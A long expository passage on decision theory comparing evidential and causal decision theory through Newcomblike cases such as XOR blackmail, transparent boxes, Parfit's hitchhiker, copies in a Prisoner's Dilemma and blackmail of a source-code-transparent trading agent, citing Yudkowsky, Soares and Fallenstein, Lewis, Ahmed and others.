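In the message, she explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, but she doesn't say which case has come about. Philosophers also call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because she writes only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

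Consider the agent's position before any message can arrive. It can compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a message comes | Message comes, agent loses $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if a message comes | No message, agent loses nothing | Message comes, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

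By its own standard, an evidential agent should be willing to give up almost $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing before a message arrives. Once one does, however, the agent pays, because paying is better news. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

The agent gains nothing by paying, because scandals happen 0.4% of the time under either policy. The policy only affects how often the researcher writes. She writes to a paying agent 99.6% of the time and to a refusing agent 0.4% of the time. A causal agent would refuse, because paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

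### Seeing the money first

Gibbard and Harper described a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before she decides whether to take the thousand dollars. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent. Suppose an evidential agent sees the million. She is certain it is there whether or not she takes the thousand, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. If she sees an empty box, she compares $1,000 with nothing and again takes both. The predictor can foresee this. If it is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 before the game starts, but she would expect $900,000 if she could bind herself to leave the thousand whatever she saw.

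An evidential agent has the same problem if she is merely able to look. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) discusses a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor foresees both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. If she does not pay, she will see the contents, take both boxes and probably get only $1,000. If she pays, she will stay ignorant, take one box and probably get the million. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an evidential agent should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box.

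The reason lies in how EDT averages over the things an agent might learn. If i stands for each possible answer to a question, the evidential value of an act is

V(a) = Σ P(i | a) × V(a and i)

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whether the box is full or empty. But before she looks, the weights P(i | a) depend on the act. A full box gets 90% of the weight if she takes one box and only 10% if she takes both. After she looks, all the weight falls on what she saw, whichever act she is considering, so the acts differ only by the $1,000. She can therefore know in advance that she will change her preference no matter what she sees.

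Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He thinks that EDT violates this principle and that CDT does not. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without any further information, an evidential agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game. Suppose instead that a reliable predictor tells her before each game whether she will win her bet. If she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game.

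Defenders of EDT have disputed this example. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price criticized Arntzenius for relying on predictions about whether bets will win, which are odd to have, and on an argument that concerns only the long run. Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more formal doubt in *Desire Reflection*, where he sketches a proof that if an agent knows how desirable she will find something after rationally taking in new evidence, she must already find it that desirable. The formula above supports this, since an act with the same value on every answer also has that value on average. But this rules out only a foreseeable change in the value of a single act, whereas Arntzenius's bettor foresees a change in how two acts compare.

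Schwarz presses the comparative point against EDT in a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, writing that its defenders need to explain what is wrong with a general principle of preference reflection. Under this principle, roughly, if you would prefer one act to another given any answer to some question, you should prefer it now. An evidential theorist can reply that the probabilities of the answers differ between the two acts. A causal theorist will say that they should not differ if the agent has no influence over the answer, which returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

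It is also unclear how bad it is to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem on which a rational agent will always make a free and relevant observation before she acts, but Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that its premises are open to doubt for reasons that have nothing to do with EDT. Suppose an unmarked clock has one hand that can point to any of 60 positions, and you can judge its position only to within one place. Someone offers you two bets, one on an odd number and one on an even number, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. If you don't look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand points, because the positions on either side of it always have the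 opposite parity.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker rule in place of Good's theorem. A rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, which includes having the option to do the same thing whatever the answer is. In Optional Newcomb, the evidential agent would not object to seeing inside the box if she could also bind herself to one-box regardless. She wants to avoid her own later response to the information. The case therefore seems to me to raise the same problem as the transparent boxes, and not a separate objection to EDT.

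### Two separate faults

An evidential agent does two things that can get her into trouble. She treats a correlation as a reason to act even when her act has no influence on the thing it is correlated with. She also updates, which means that she evaluates her options by the beliefs she has after observing something. A causal agent updates too, but ignores mere correlations. We can also imagine an evidential agent who does not update, and who instead follows whichever plan looks best by the beliefs she had before she observed anything. Comparing the two shows which habit is to blame in each problem:

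| Problem | Causal agent who updates | Evidential agent who does not update |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Soda | Eats vanilla | Eats chocolate |
| Evidential blackmail | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |
| Transparent boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |

The agent would have bound herself to eat vanilla, refuse to pay and take one box. Ignoring observations doesn't help in the soda case, because the agent at the counter hasn't made any. Her mistake there comes entirely from the correlation. With the transparent boxes, the correlation is gone by the time she chooses, and her mistake comes entirely from updating. Blackmail requires a victim who both relies on correlations and updates on what she observes. A repair of EDT that removes only one of these habits will leave either the soda case or the transparent boxes unsolved.

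A defender of EDT might answer that none of these problems is decision-determined in Yudkowsky's strict sense. The soda an agent drank affects her payment, and in the other two cases her outcome can depend on how she would have responded to a message or a full box that she never sees. This is a fair point about the definition, but an agent who follows EDT can still pay $100 million for nothing.

### The tickle defence

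Some evidential theorists deny that a self-aware agent would eat the chocolate in the first place. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, develops the best recent version of their argument, which goes back to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Suppose that your little finger tickles whenever Newcomb's predictor has filled the opaque box. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something just as useful, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. If a hidden cause influences what she does, it must work by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. So if T is a full description of these, then

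P(state | act and T) = P(state | T)

The probability of each state is now the same for every act, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

Brian Skyrms objected that an agent might never reach this point. In his model, she starts out undecided and keeps shifting toward whichever act has the higher evidential value. As she grows more certain of her choice, she learns more about her motives, and the correlation between her act and the contents of the box weakens. In Newcomb's problem, she first shifts toward one-boxing. But one-boxing has the higher value only while it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, since a 0.1% chance of $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 she would give up. When the difference in probability falls to 0.1 points, the two acts tie and she stops deliberating. Unless she was nearly sure of two-boxing to begin with, she ends up almost decided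 on one-boxing.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms's agent stops too early. At the tie, her choice would still be evidence about the box, so she has reason to keep examining her motives. He assumes instead that the gap keeps closing as long as she deliberates, however close she is to a decision. Two-boxing then becomes the better option, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

This result holds for an agent who acts with what Huttegger calls "integrity", meaning that her choice comes only from her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He grants that the defence can fail if she thinks hidden factors influence her, or that the predictor understands her better than she understands herself. David Lewis had already complained that decision theory should also advise people with imperfect self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the theories,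 and that whether real people can follow them is a different question.

The defence does fairly well against Newcomb's Soda. If the agent could feel her craving, she would know which soda she had drunk before she chose, and would eat vanilla for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky blocks this by making the craving undetectable, but then she lacks integrity in Huttegger's sense. The 90% figure also cannot come from a population in which everyone follows EDT, because they would all eat chocolate and only half of them would have drunk Chocolate Soda. To apply the figure to herself, the agent has to believe that a soda can sway her choice despite her rule. The case is still a problem for EDT as advice to people, who are often moved by things they can't detect.

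The defence fails against the blackmailer, as Soares and Fallenstein claim. Once the message has arrived, the agent knows that it will either pay and have no scandal or refuse and have one, so the probability of a scandal is 0 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. Knowing its own motives cannot make those probabilities equal while both acts remain possible. The defence would be stronger if the researcher were fallible. The defence is irrelevant to the transparent boxes, where the agent's act is not evidence of anything she doesn't already know.

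Where the defence works, it also turns evidential agents into two-boxers. EDT then loses its one clear success on the self-recommendation test, because before the prediction these agents would want to bind themselves to one-boxing. An evidential theorist could try to keep both answers by saying that an agent's self-knowledge covers the effects of the soda but not whatever the predictor saw in her. The theorist would then have to explain why it covers one and not the other.

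### Managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich that feels safer with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they do not think one-boxing proves it, because other theories recommend one-boxing without treating the act as news. They offer a case that does not involve a predictor.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds with a colored light. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now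 sees a red light.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, the light means he has a 90% chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round and looking at a light he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. The exact figures depend on a dispute about what people can learn from evidence when they don't know what time it is. On one minority view, paying makes no difference to John's credence. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one flash bright and the other dim so that John never has the same experience twice. Then his credence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does, so an evidential agent who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay.

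Before the first round, the same agent would bind himself not to pay. He faces a 50% chance of torture under either policy, and paying would only cost him a dollar or two. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the relevant correlation is between his choice now and his choice in the other round.

The "why ain't you rich" argument also counts against EDT in this case, since people who pay have less money and are tortured just as often as people who don't. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues more broadly that evidential agents' wealth in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, constructs a sequence of choices in which an evidential agent is guaranteed to finish poorer than a causal one. Ahmed has replied that Wells's two agents expect different things of themselves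 and so do not face the same decision problem, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept this reply.

Ahmed defends EDT at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, arguing that agents should care about what their options indicate and do not need causal knowledge to choose well. Isaacs and Levinstein report him as saying that the ostrich charge has several meanings, some of which apply to every standard theory. He would reserve the term for a theory that recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because learning that you had taken it would not be good news about anything else. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and do not insist on the word "ostrich". They object that John pays to change what a red light indicates even though the coin has already landed.

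## Does causal decision theory recommend itself?

A causal agent in John's place would keep her dollar, and before the first round she would have committed to keeping it. She also has no trouble with the soda trial or the message about a scandal. In Newcomb's problem, however, her approval of her own rule depends on whether the predictor has already examined her.

### Before and after the prediction

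Suppose that a causal agent can rewrite her decision rule, and that she hears about Newcomb's problem the day before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky compares two of her options. She can leave her rule alone, or she can add an exception that has her take only the opaque box whenever she faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor never errs, she can expect these results:

Keep the rule: $1,000

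Add the exception: $1,000,000

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her expected payoff is $101,000 without the exception and $900,000 with it, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the exception. An evidential agent one-boxes because of the same two figures, but the causal agent reaches them by causal reasoning, since the predictor will examine her mind or code and find the exception. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the rewrite to the prediction, and another from the prediction to the box. Intervening on the rewrite cuts only the arrows that lead into it, so its effect on the box remains.

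Now suppose that she first hears about the game after the predictor has left. No arrow runs from the rewrite to the box any more. If p is her credence that the box is full, then:

Keep the rule: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Add the exception: p × $1,000,000

The exception would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She would even pay up to $1,000 to stop someone else from adding it.

She may not know whether the predictor has already examined her. With a 90% accurate predictor, the exception gains her $799,000 if the examination is yet to happen and loses her $1,000 if it is over, so it is worth adding if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 800 chance that the examination is yet to happen. An exception that applies only to examinations after the rewrite would be even better for her.

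Most causal theorists accept these calculations, because the calculations use only causal decision theory. Making an irrevocable resolution before the prediction is like pressing a button that fills the box, and no causal theorist would advise against pressing that button. The agent doesn't contradict herself, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. She binds herself in order to influence the predictor, much as Column paid for a visible commitment in order to influence Row, and not because she expects her preferences to change.

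Gibbard and Harper thought that Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem had the same structure. Yudkowsky infers from the reasoning above that they differ, even from a causal agent's point of view. In Solomon's problem, a causal agent who expects to be offered gum has no reason to commit to refusing it, however far in advance, because her commitment won't change her genes.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

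If a causal theorist admits she would pay to become a one-boxer, one-boxers will ask why she doesn't simply take one box. She wants the money as much as they do, but only they became millionaires.

Gibbard and Harper answer that the wealth of one-boxers is evidence about the predictor, not about rationality. Someone who predicts behavior well and chooses to reward people he expects to act irrationally will make irrational people rich. Lewis makes the same point in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Two-boxers did not turn down a million dollars, because there was no million for them to take when they chose. He prefers to call one-boxing "pre-rewarded", since the money comes before the act and isn't caused by it.

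In *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica and a two-boxer named Chloe have this argument. Chloe points out that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly. Chloe thinks we should compare people who had the same money in front of them. When the opaque box is full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000, and when it is empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Erica thinks we should compare everyone who played. One-boxers are richer on average by that comparison, but only because far more of them find the opaque box full.

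Lewis, who was a two-boxer, wanted to know whether his opponents had to accept his moral. It would be neutral ground if a predictor could pre-reward irrationality on anyone's account of what irrationality is, including an evidential theorist's. He therefore imagined a predictor who changes sides, and who now leaves a million dollars just when he expects the subject to make the choice that EDT forbids. Let M be the proposition that the million is there. One-boxing has the higher evidential value if P(M | one box) exceeds P(M | both boxes) by more than 0.001, the probability of a million dollars that is worth $1,000. There are three possibilities:

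- The difference is less than 0.001. EDT then forbids one-boxing, so the predictor rewards it. That makes P(M | one box) close to 1 and P(M | both boxes) close to 0, and the difference is nearly 1.
- The difference is more than 0.001. EDT then forbids two-boxing, so the predictor rewards that instead, and the difference is close to −1.
- The difference is exactly 0.001. EDT then forbids neither choice, so the predictor never leaves the million. Both probabilities are close to 0, and there is no such difference between them.

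Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot carry out his plan. If he convincingly announces that he rewards a choice, EDT will recommend that choice. Some people suggested to Lewis that an evidential agent could be certain from the start that she will take both boxes, which would leave P(M | one box) undefined and block the proof. Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating cannot yet be certain what she will do.

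Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently maintain that the money proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree. Meacham finds this an unsatisfying reply to one-boxers because it shows only that causal decision theory is consistent, which should surprise nobody. He thinks causal theorists do better to point to cases where evidential agents also end up poor, such as the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. Lewis's proof allows such cases because it concerns what an agent expects when she chooses, and an evidential agent who can see the money already knows what she will get. But showing that EDT has the same trouble does not show that causal decision theory recommends itself.

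### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce gave a fuller version of the causal defence in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. If a psychologist predicted that you would refuse an offer of $1,000, he has already put $1,000,000 in your bank account. Rachel, a causal theorist, takes the $1,000 and finds that he put nothing in her account. Irene refuses it and gets the $1,000,000. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the type of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She says that they both knew this, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did.

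Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks that Rachel "can and should admit" that she does, but that this doesn't count against her choice. She is wishing for Irene's options, and if she had them she would still take the thousand:

| | Refuses the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel's options | $0 | $1,000 |
| Irene's options | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

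Rachel's envy of Irene isn't odd, because Irene's worse option is a thousand times as good as Rachel's better one. Someone with the gene CGTA can likewise envy people without it and still be right to chew gum.

Yudkowsky thinks this comparison fails because of what Rachel would have to change about herself. The woman with the gene wishes for different genes, and people with those genes can still chew gum. Rachel wishes only to be someone who refuses the money, whatever genes, upbringing or way of reasoning lead her to refuse it, and nobody can be that person and also take the money. If the psychologist is infallible, no one receives $1,001,000. People get the pair of options Rachel envies only by being disposed to choose the one she thinks is wrong.

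Rachel can reply that her type is already fixed, so when she chooses, she can no more influence it than she could a gene. Gloria, who always picks the best decision-type, would answer that her type is whatever she is now deciding it will be. Joyce's distinction shows that Rachel can wish to be different and still take the money without contradicting herself, but it doesn't show that her theory recommends itself. Rachel admits that it doesn't, but denies that this matters.

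### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Causal theorists sometimes add that anyone could invent a predictor who punishes some rival theory. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor checks at 7am whether a woman named Quenya follows a theory called Q, and leaves the opaque box empty if she does. Everyone else finds a million dollars in it. Every sensible agent takes both boxes in this game, because the contents do not depend in any way on how many boxes the agent takes. Quenya ends up poorer than the others, but no different choice would have helped her, so we shouldn't think less of Q.

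Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, treats everyone who takes one box alike, whatever their reasons. Decision theorists already assume this when they write a payoff table with a row for each act. If the table instead had a row for each theory, and the row for Q listed $1,000,000, nobody would accept that as an argument for Q.

A causal theorist can object more generally that we make decisions in order to bring things about, and a game that pays us according to a prediction of our decisions uses them for something else. It is like a game that pays people to believe that the sky is green. Taking the money might be sensible, but we wouldn't revise our theory of evidence to fit the game. This objection is reasonable when the predictor is an alien who hands out boxes. To answer it, one-boxers need an example in which the predictor has ordinary reasons to care what you will do.

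### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky finds one in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car has broken down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver for miles has stopped. You have no money with you, so you promise him a reward when you get home. But you are a hopeless liar, and you know that you never do what will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying will be worse for you. The driver can tell from your face that you won't pay, so he leaves you there.

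In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is entirely selfish. The trip will cost him $20 in food and gas, and the hitchhiker has offered him $100, so he expects to profit if there is more than a 20% chance that she will pay. He has no opinion about whether paying is rational and only needs to distinguish hitchhikers who will pay from those who won't. A causal agent won't pay, because once she is home she reasons that the rescue has already happened and that paying will cause only the loss of $100. She would gladly have bound herself to pay before he looked at her, if she could have.

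Nobody is quite as transparent as Parfit's hitchhiker, but Yudkowsky argues that a little transparency is enough to make it worthwhile to be someone who pays. He imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read small facial movements. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you. Being someone who pays costs you at most $100, so it is worthwhile if it raises your chance of rescue by more than 0.01 percentage points. Yudkowsky adds that if other people's treatment of you depends even slightly on your dispositions, causal decision theory gets your expected utilities slightly wrong. That is correct by Gloria's standard, but often it will not matter. An error of one part in ten thousand changes what you should do only if the stakes are very unequal, the options are nearly tied, or you are choosing an amount on a continuous scale.

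A causal theorist might try to explain our trust in each other by reputation instead. If future drivers will hear whether you paid, then paying causes them to trust you, and CDT recommends it. Similarly, a causal agent who expects to play Newcomb's game again may take one box today to influence the next prediction. Taking one box costs her $1,000, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full box next time by more than 0.1 percentage points.

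This doesn't help with every predictor. If the predictor is right about 90% of choices in each round, no matter what the player did before, her choice in the first round has no effect on the prediction in the second. Even when the predictor looks at her past choices, she may have no reason to take one box. In a game of five rounds, she will take both boxes in the fifth, because there is no later prediction to influence. The predictor knows this and leaves the box empty in that round whatever she does in the fourth. So she has no reason to take one box in the fourth round, and by the same argument none in the third, second or first. Being unsure how many rounds there will be doesn't help either, as long as both sides know some upper limit.

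Yudkowsky concedes that the hitchhiker's problem isn't decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. He calls it "decision-contaminated" instead. Better face-reading wouldn't fully solve this. The definition requires the agent to make a decision, and a hitchhiker left in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay. The proof that no one can outperform Gloria therefore doesn't apply. The example still shows that a selfish, ordinary person can have good reason to treat you according to what you would do later. A causal agent who expects to meet such people has practical reasons to want a different rule.

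### What would she change into?

Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent would want to become Gloria. His example is Reena, a causal agent who can make resolutions she is sure to keep. If she learns that she will face a decision-determined problem but not which one, she cannot resolve on a particular act, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If she thinks she might meet such problems without warning, she can extend the resolution to every decision-determined problem whose outcome depends on more than her past acts. The remaining decision-determined problems are action-determined, and she and Gloria already agree on those. Her resolution therefore makes her the same as Gloria in every problem for which Gloria has an answer.

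The argument assumes that Reena makes her resolution before the predictor does anything, because only then can the resolution cause both her later act and the prediction of it. Soares and Fallenstein drop this assumption and find that she would adopt a narrower rule. An agent who applies CDT at time t will rewrite herself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal relations at t.

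The difference is easiest to see with dates. Suppose the agent rewrites herself on Tuesday and plays Newcomb's game on Friday. The predictor either scanned her on Monday or will scan her on Wednesday, and she will find out which before she plays. Let p be her credence that the opaque box is full if the scan was on Monday. The predictor is right 90% of the time. On Tuesday, she assigns these causal expected utilities to three rules:

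| Rule adopted on Tuesday | If scanned on Monday | If scanned on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Always take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Take one box only if scanned after the rewrite | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $900,000 |

The third rule does at least as well as the others in both columns, and better than each of them in one column. So if she thinks either scan is possible, she adopts the third rule, whereas Gloria would follow the second.

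By Gloria's standard, the agent loses far more than the $1,000 she gains. A good predictor who scanned her on Monday would have foreseen the rewrite and that she would still take both boxes on Friday, so p is about 10% and she can expect $101,000. If she were someone who would adopt the second rule on Tuesday, the predictor would have foreseen that, and she could expect $900,000. Even if she knows all this on Tuesday, she treats p as fixed because nothing she does then can causally affect Monday's prediction.

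The successor rule is nicknamed "son of CDT". The Arbital article *Son of CDT* says the new agent treats the moment of its creation as one "of magical significance". The agent takes one box if the predictor examined it after that moment.

The date stands in for a causal relation. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Monday but waits until Thursday to fill the box, using only Monday's scan. The box is still empty when she rewrites herself on Tuesday, but the rewrite cannot influence what goes into it, so she will take both boxes. The rule also excludes a stranger she meets on Friday who happens to think just as she does. Her rewrite did not cause the stranger to think that way, so she gives no weight to the resemblance.

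Unlike CDT, the successor rule recommends itself. Soares and Fallenstein say that an ordinary causal agent's "optimization target" drifts. Her preferences stay the same, but she keeps recalculating which things her acts can influence, so what she wants on Monday for her later self to do may not be what that self wants on Wednesday. An agent with the successor rule goes on using Tuesday's causal relations, so if you ask her on Thursday which rule to have, she will choose the one she has. The rule still contains an arbitrary date. Two causal agents who differ only in that one rewrites herself on Tuesday and the other on Thursday will treat a Wednesday scan differently, and each will be satisfied with her own rule.

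### A copy made on Monday

The same limit appears when the other party is a copy of the agent and not a predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the agent's first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players are identical and deterministic, and each knows this. They cannot communicate, and neither can influence the other. A causal agent assigns some probability p to her copy's cooperating and keeps it the same for both of her acts:

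Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

She and her copy both defect, and each gets 1. If both had cooperated, each would have got 2. Many causal theorists, including Lewis and Joyce, think defecting is still rational, for the reason they give in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein reply that her calculation includes outcomes that cannot happen. Two identical programs with the same input cannot give different outputs, so the only possible payoffs are 2 each and 1 each.

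This matters even if the copy is imperfect. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, agents who cooperate average 1.8 and agents who defect average 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators do better on average whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time.

Suppose the agent can rewrite herself on Tuesday and must play on Friday. If she is copied on Wednesday, the copy will inherit whatever rule she adopts. Adopting a rule of cooperating with the copy causes both to cooperate, so she expects 2 from adopting it and 1 from keeping CDT. If she was copied on Monday, her rewrite affects only herself. Her choice is again between 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, where p is the probability that her copy rewrites itself to cooperate, so she keeps CDT. The copy has the same opportunity on Tuesday and reasons the same way, so both defect on Friday.

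CDT's advice is uncontroversial in a similar case. If an outside programmer could alter one of the two copies after the copying, and wanted that one to do well, he should make it defect, because his decision has no connection with what the other copy will do. CDT treats the agent's own decision the same way, even though her copy is deciding the same question by the same reasoning.

### Blackmail with stolen source code

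Soares and Fallenstein also describe two threats that work against causal agents. In counterfactual blackmail, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial intelligence that trades stocks, and can predict its actions perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the agent has a day to stop it by paying her $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

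Once the virus is out, an unmodified causal agent will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because she foresaw this. If the agent were going to refuse, she would not have released it, and the agent would have lost nothing. A causal agent has a reason to pay here because the payment prevents the larger loss, unlike a payment to the researcher who wrote about a scandal. An evidential agent who has seen the virus also pays.

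A causal agent that sees the danger before the researcher obtains its code can protect itself by rewriting itself to refuse. The researcher then reads the new code and gives up the idea. Since the agent would otherwise lose $100 million, it should be willing to pay almost that much for the rewrite.

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows that it can, and she takes this into account in her prediction. The agent would be safe if it were the kind of agent that uses this opportunity to bind itself to refuse, because she could work that out from the old code. But a causal agent doesn't use the opportunity. It regards her prediction as depending on the old code alone, which no rewrite can now change. If q is its credence that she will release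 the virus, its expected losses are:

Bind itself to refuse: q × $150 million

Leave its rule alone: q × $100 million

For any q above zero, binding itself to refuse payment looks like a mistake to the agent. So it leaves its rule alone, the researcher predicts that it will do this and then pay, and it loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if q is 1, the agent would pay $49 million to stop someone from binding it to refuse, since losing $149 million in total is better than losing $150 million.

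Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent, because the researcher works from its original code, which predates every rewrite. Meacham makes a similar point about a human agent whose choice is predicted before she is born. As a causal agent, she will never see any reason to bind herself to one-boxing, no matter how early in life she can do so.

### An agent who might be the prediction

The causal agent's reasoning about earlier scans assumes that she knows she is the person in front of the real boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, question this assumption. The predictor may predict her choice by simulating her. If the simulation has the same experiences as she does, perhaps she should give some credence to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causally affects what is in the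 real box.

Suppose that the predictor runs one accurate simulation, and that the agent cares how much money the real person gets. Let s be her credence that she is simulated. Taking one box gains the real person $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she isn't. So CDT recommends one-boxing when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds whenever s is greater than 1/1,001. If she thinks it equally likely that she is simulated or real, taking one box is better by $499,500. She doesn't need to rewrite herself, and it makes no difference whether the scan took place on Monday or Wednesday.

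Cooper and colleagues look for reasonable beliefs of this kind that would make CDT recommend the acts an agent would have chosen as a plan in advance, across Newcomblike problems generally. The simple version above leaves some of the earlier cases unsolved. A driver who reads your face has not created anyone you might be. Being unsure which of two copies she is also doesn't help an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because whichever she is, her choice has no effect on the other. A simulated agent who cared only about her own pleasures might also see no reason to enrich someone else.

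### Does CDT endorse timeless decision theory?

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's attempt at a general theory that agrees with Gloria wherever she has an answer. He claims that a causal agent who can choose between staying as she is and imitating a timeless agent will choose to imitate one "on a large class of problems". This is true when every prediction and copy of the agent will be made after her choice. If her only options are to stay as she is or imitate, it can also be true when she isn't sure of the order, since even a small chance that the scan is still to come can make the change worthwhile.

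If she can also adopt the successor rule, she will prefer it to imitating a timeless agent whenever she thinks someone may already have scanned or copied her. The two options are equally good to her only if she is certain that nobody has. This does not weaken Yudkowsky's argument that causal agents are reflectively inconsistent, which requires only that they prefer some other rule to their own. But a causal agent who may write any rule she likes will choose one that differs from timeless decision theory. It will agree with that theory about predictions made after the rewrite, but still take both boxes from a predictor who scanned her the day before the rewrite.

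## Attempts to repair the two theories: commitment, ratification and dispositions

Few people can rewrite their own decision rule, and philosophers have looked for less drastic ways to repair EDT and CDT. Some let the agent commit to a plan in advance. Others have her reject any choice she would want to reverse as soon as she had made it. Still others evaluate her dispositions instead of her separate choices.

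### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

In McClennen's game, Column gets only 2 because Row expects him to play U. McClennen asks who is responsible for this. The cause is Column's own habit of always taking the larger payoff. If Row were sure that he would play not-U, she would play not-D, because that would give her 4 instead of 3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player would defect even if she were sure that the other would cooperate.

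A "sophisticated chooser" predicts what he will do later, treats it as a fact about the world, and uses resources to protect himself against it. Ulysses did this when he told his crew to tie him to the mast. Column does the same when he gives up part of his payoff to make a visible commitment to not-U, which leaves him with 2.8. A "resolute chooser" keeps to his plan even though nothing prevents him from abandoning it. If Row can see that Column is resolute, she plays not-D, he replies with not-U, and he gets the full 3. According to Yudkowsky, McClennen concluded that it is better to be resolute, because a sophisticated chooser has to keep spending resources on commitments.

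Being resolute helps Column only if Row recognizes it. Let r be her credence that he will play not-U whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

Not-D: 4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 3r

D: 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r

She plays not-D only if r is greater than 1/2. If she underestimates him and plays D, he keeps to his plan and gets 1, his worst possible payoff. Yudkowsky suggests that Column should instead resolve to play not-U only if Row has played not-D. Row then gets exactly 2 from playing D, so she will play not-D if her credence that he will keep to this plan is above 1/3. Column can no longer get less than 2.

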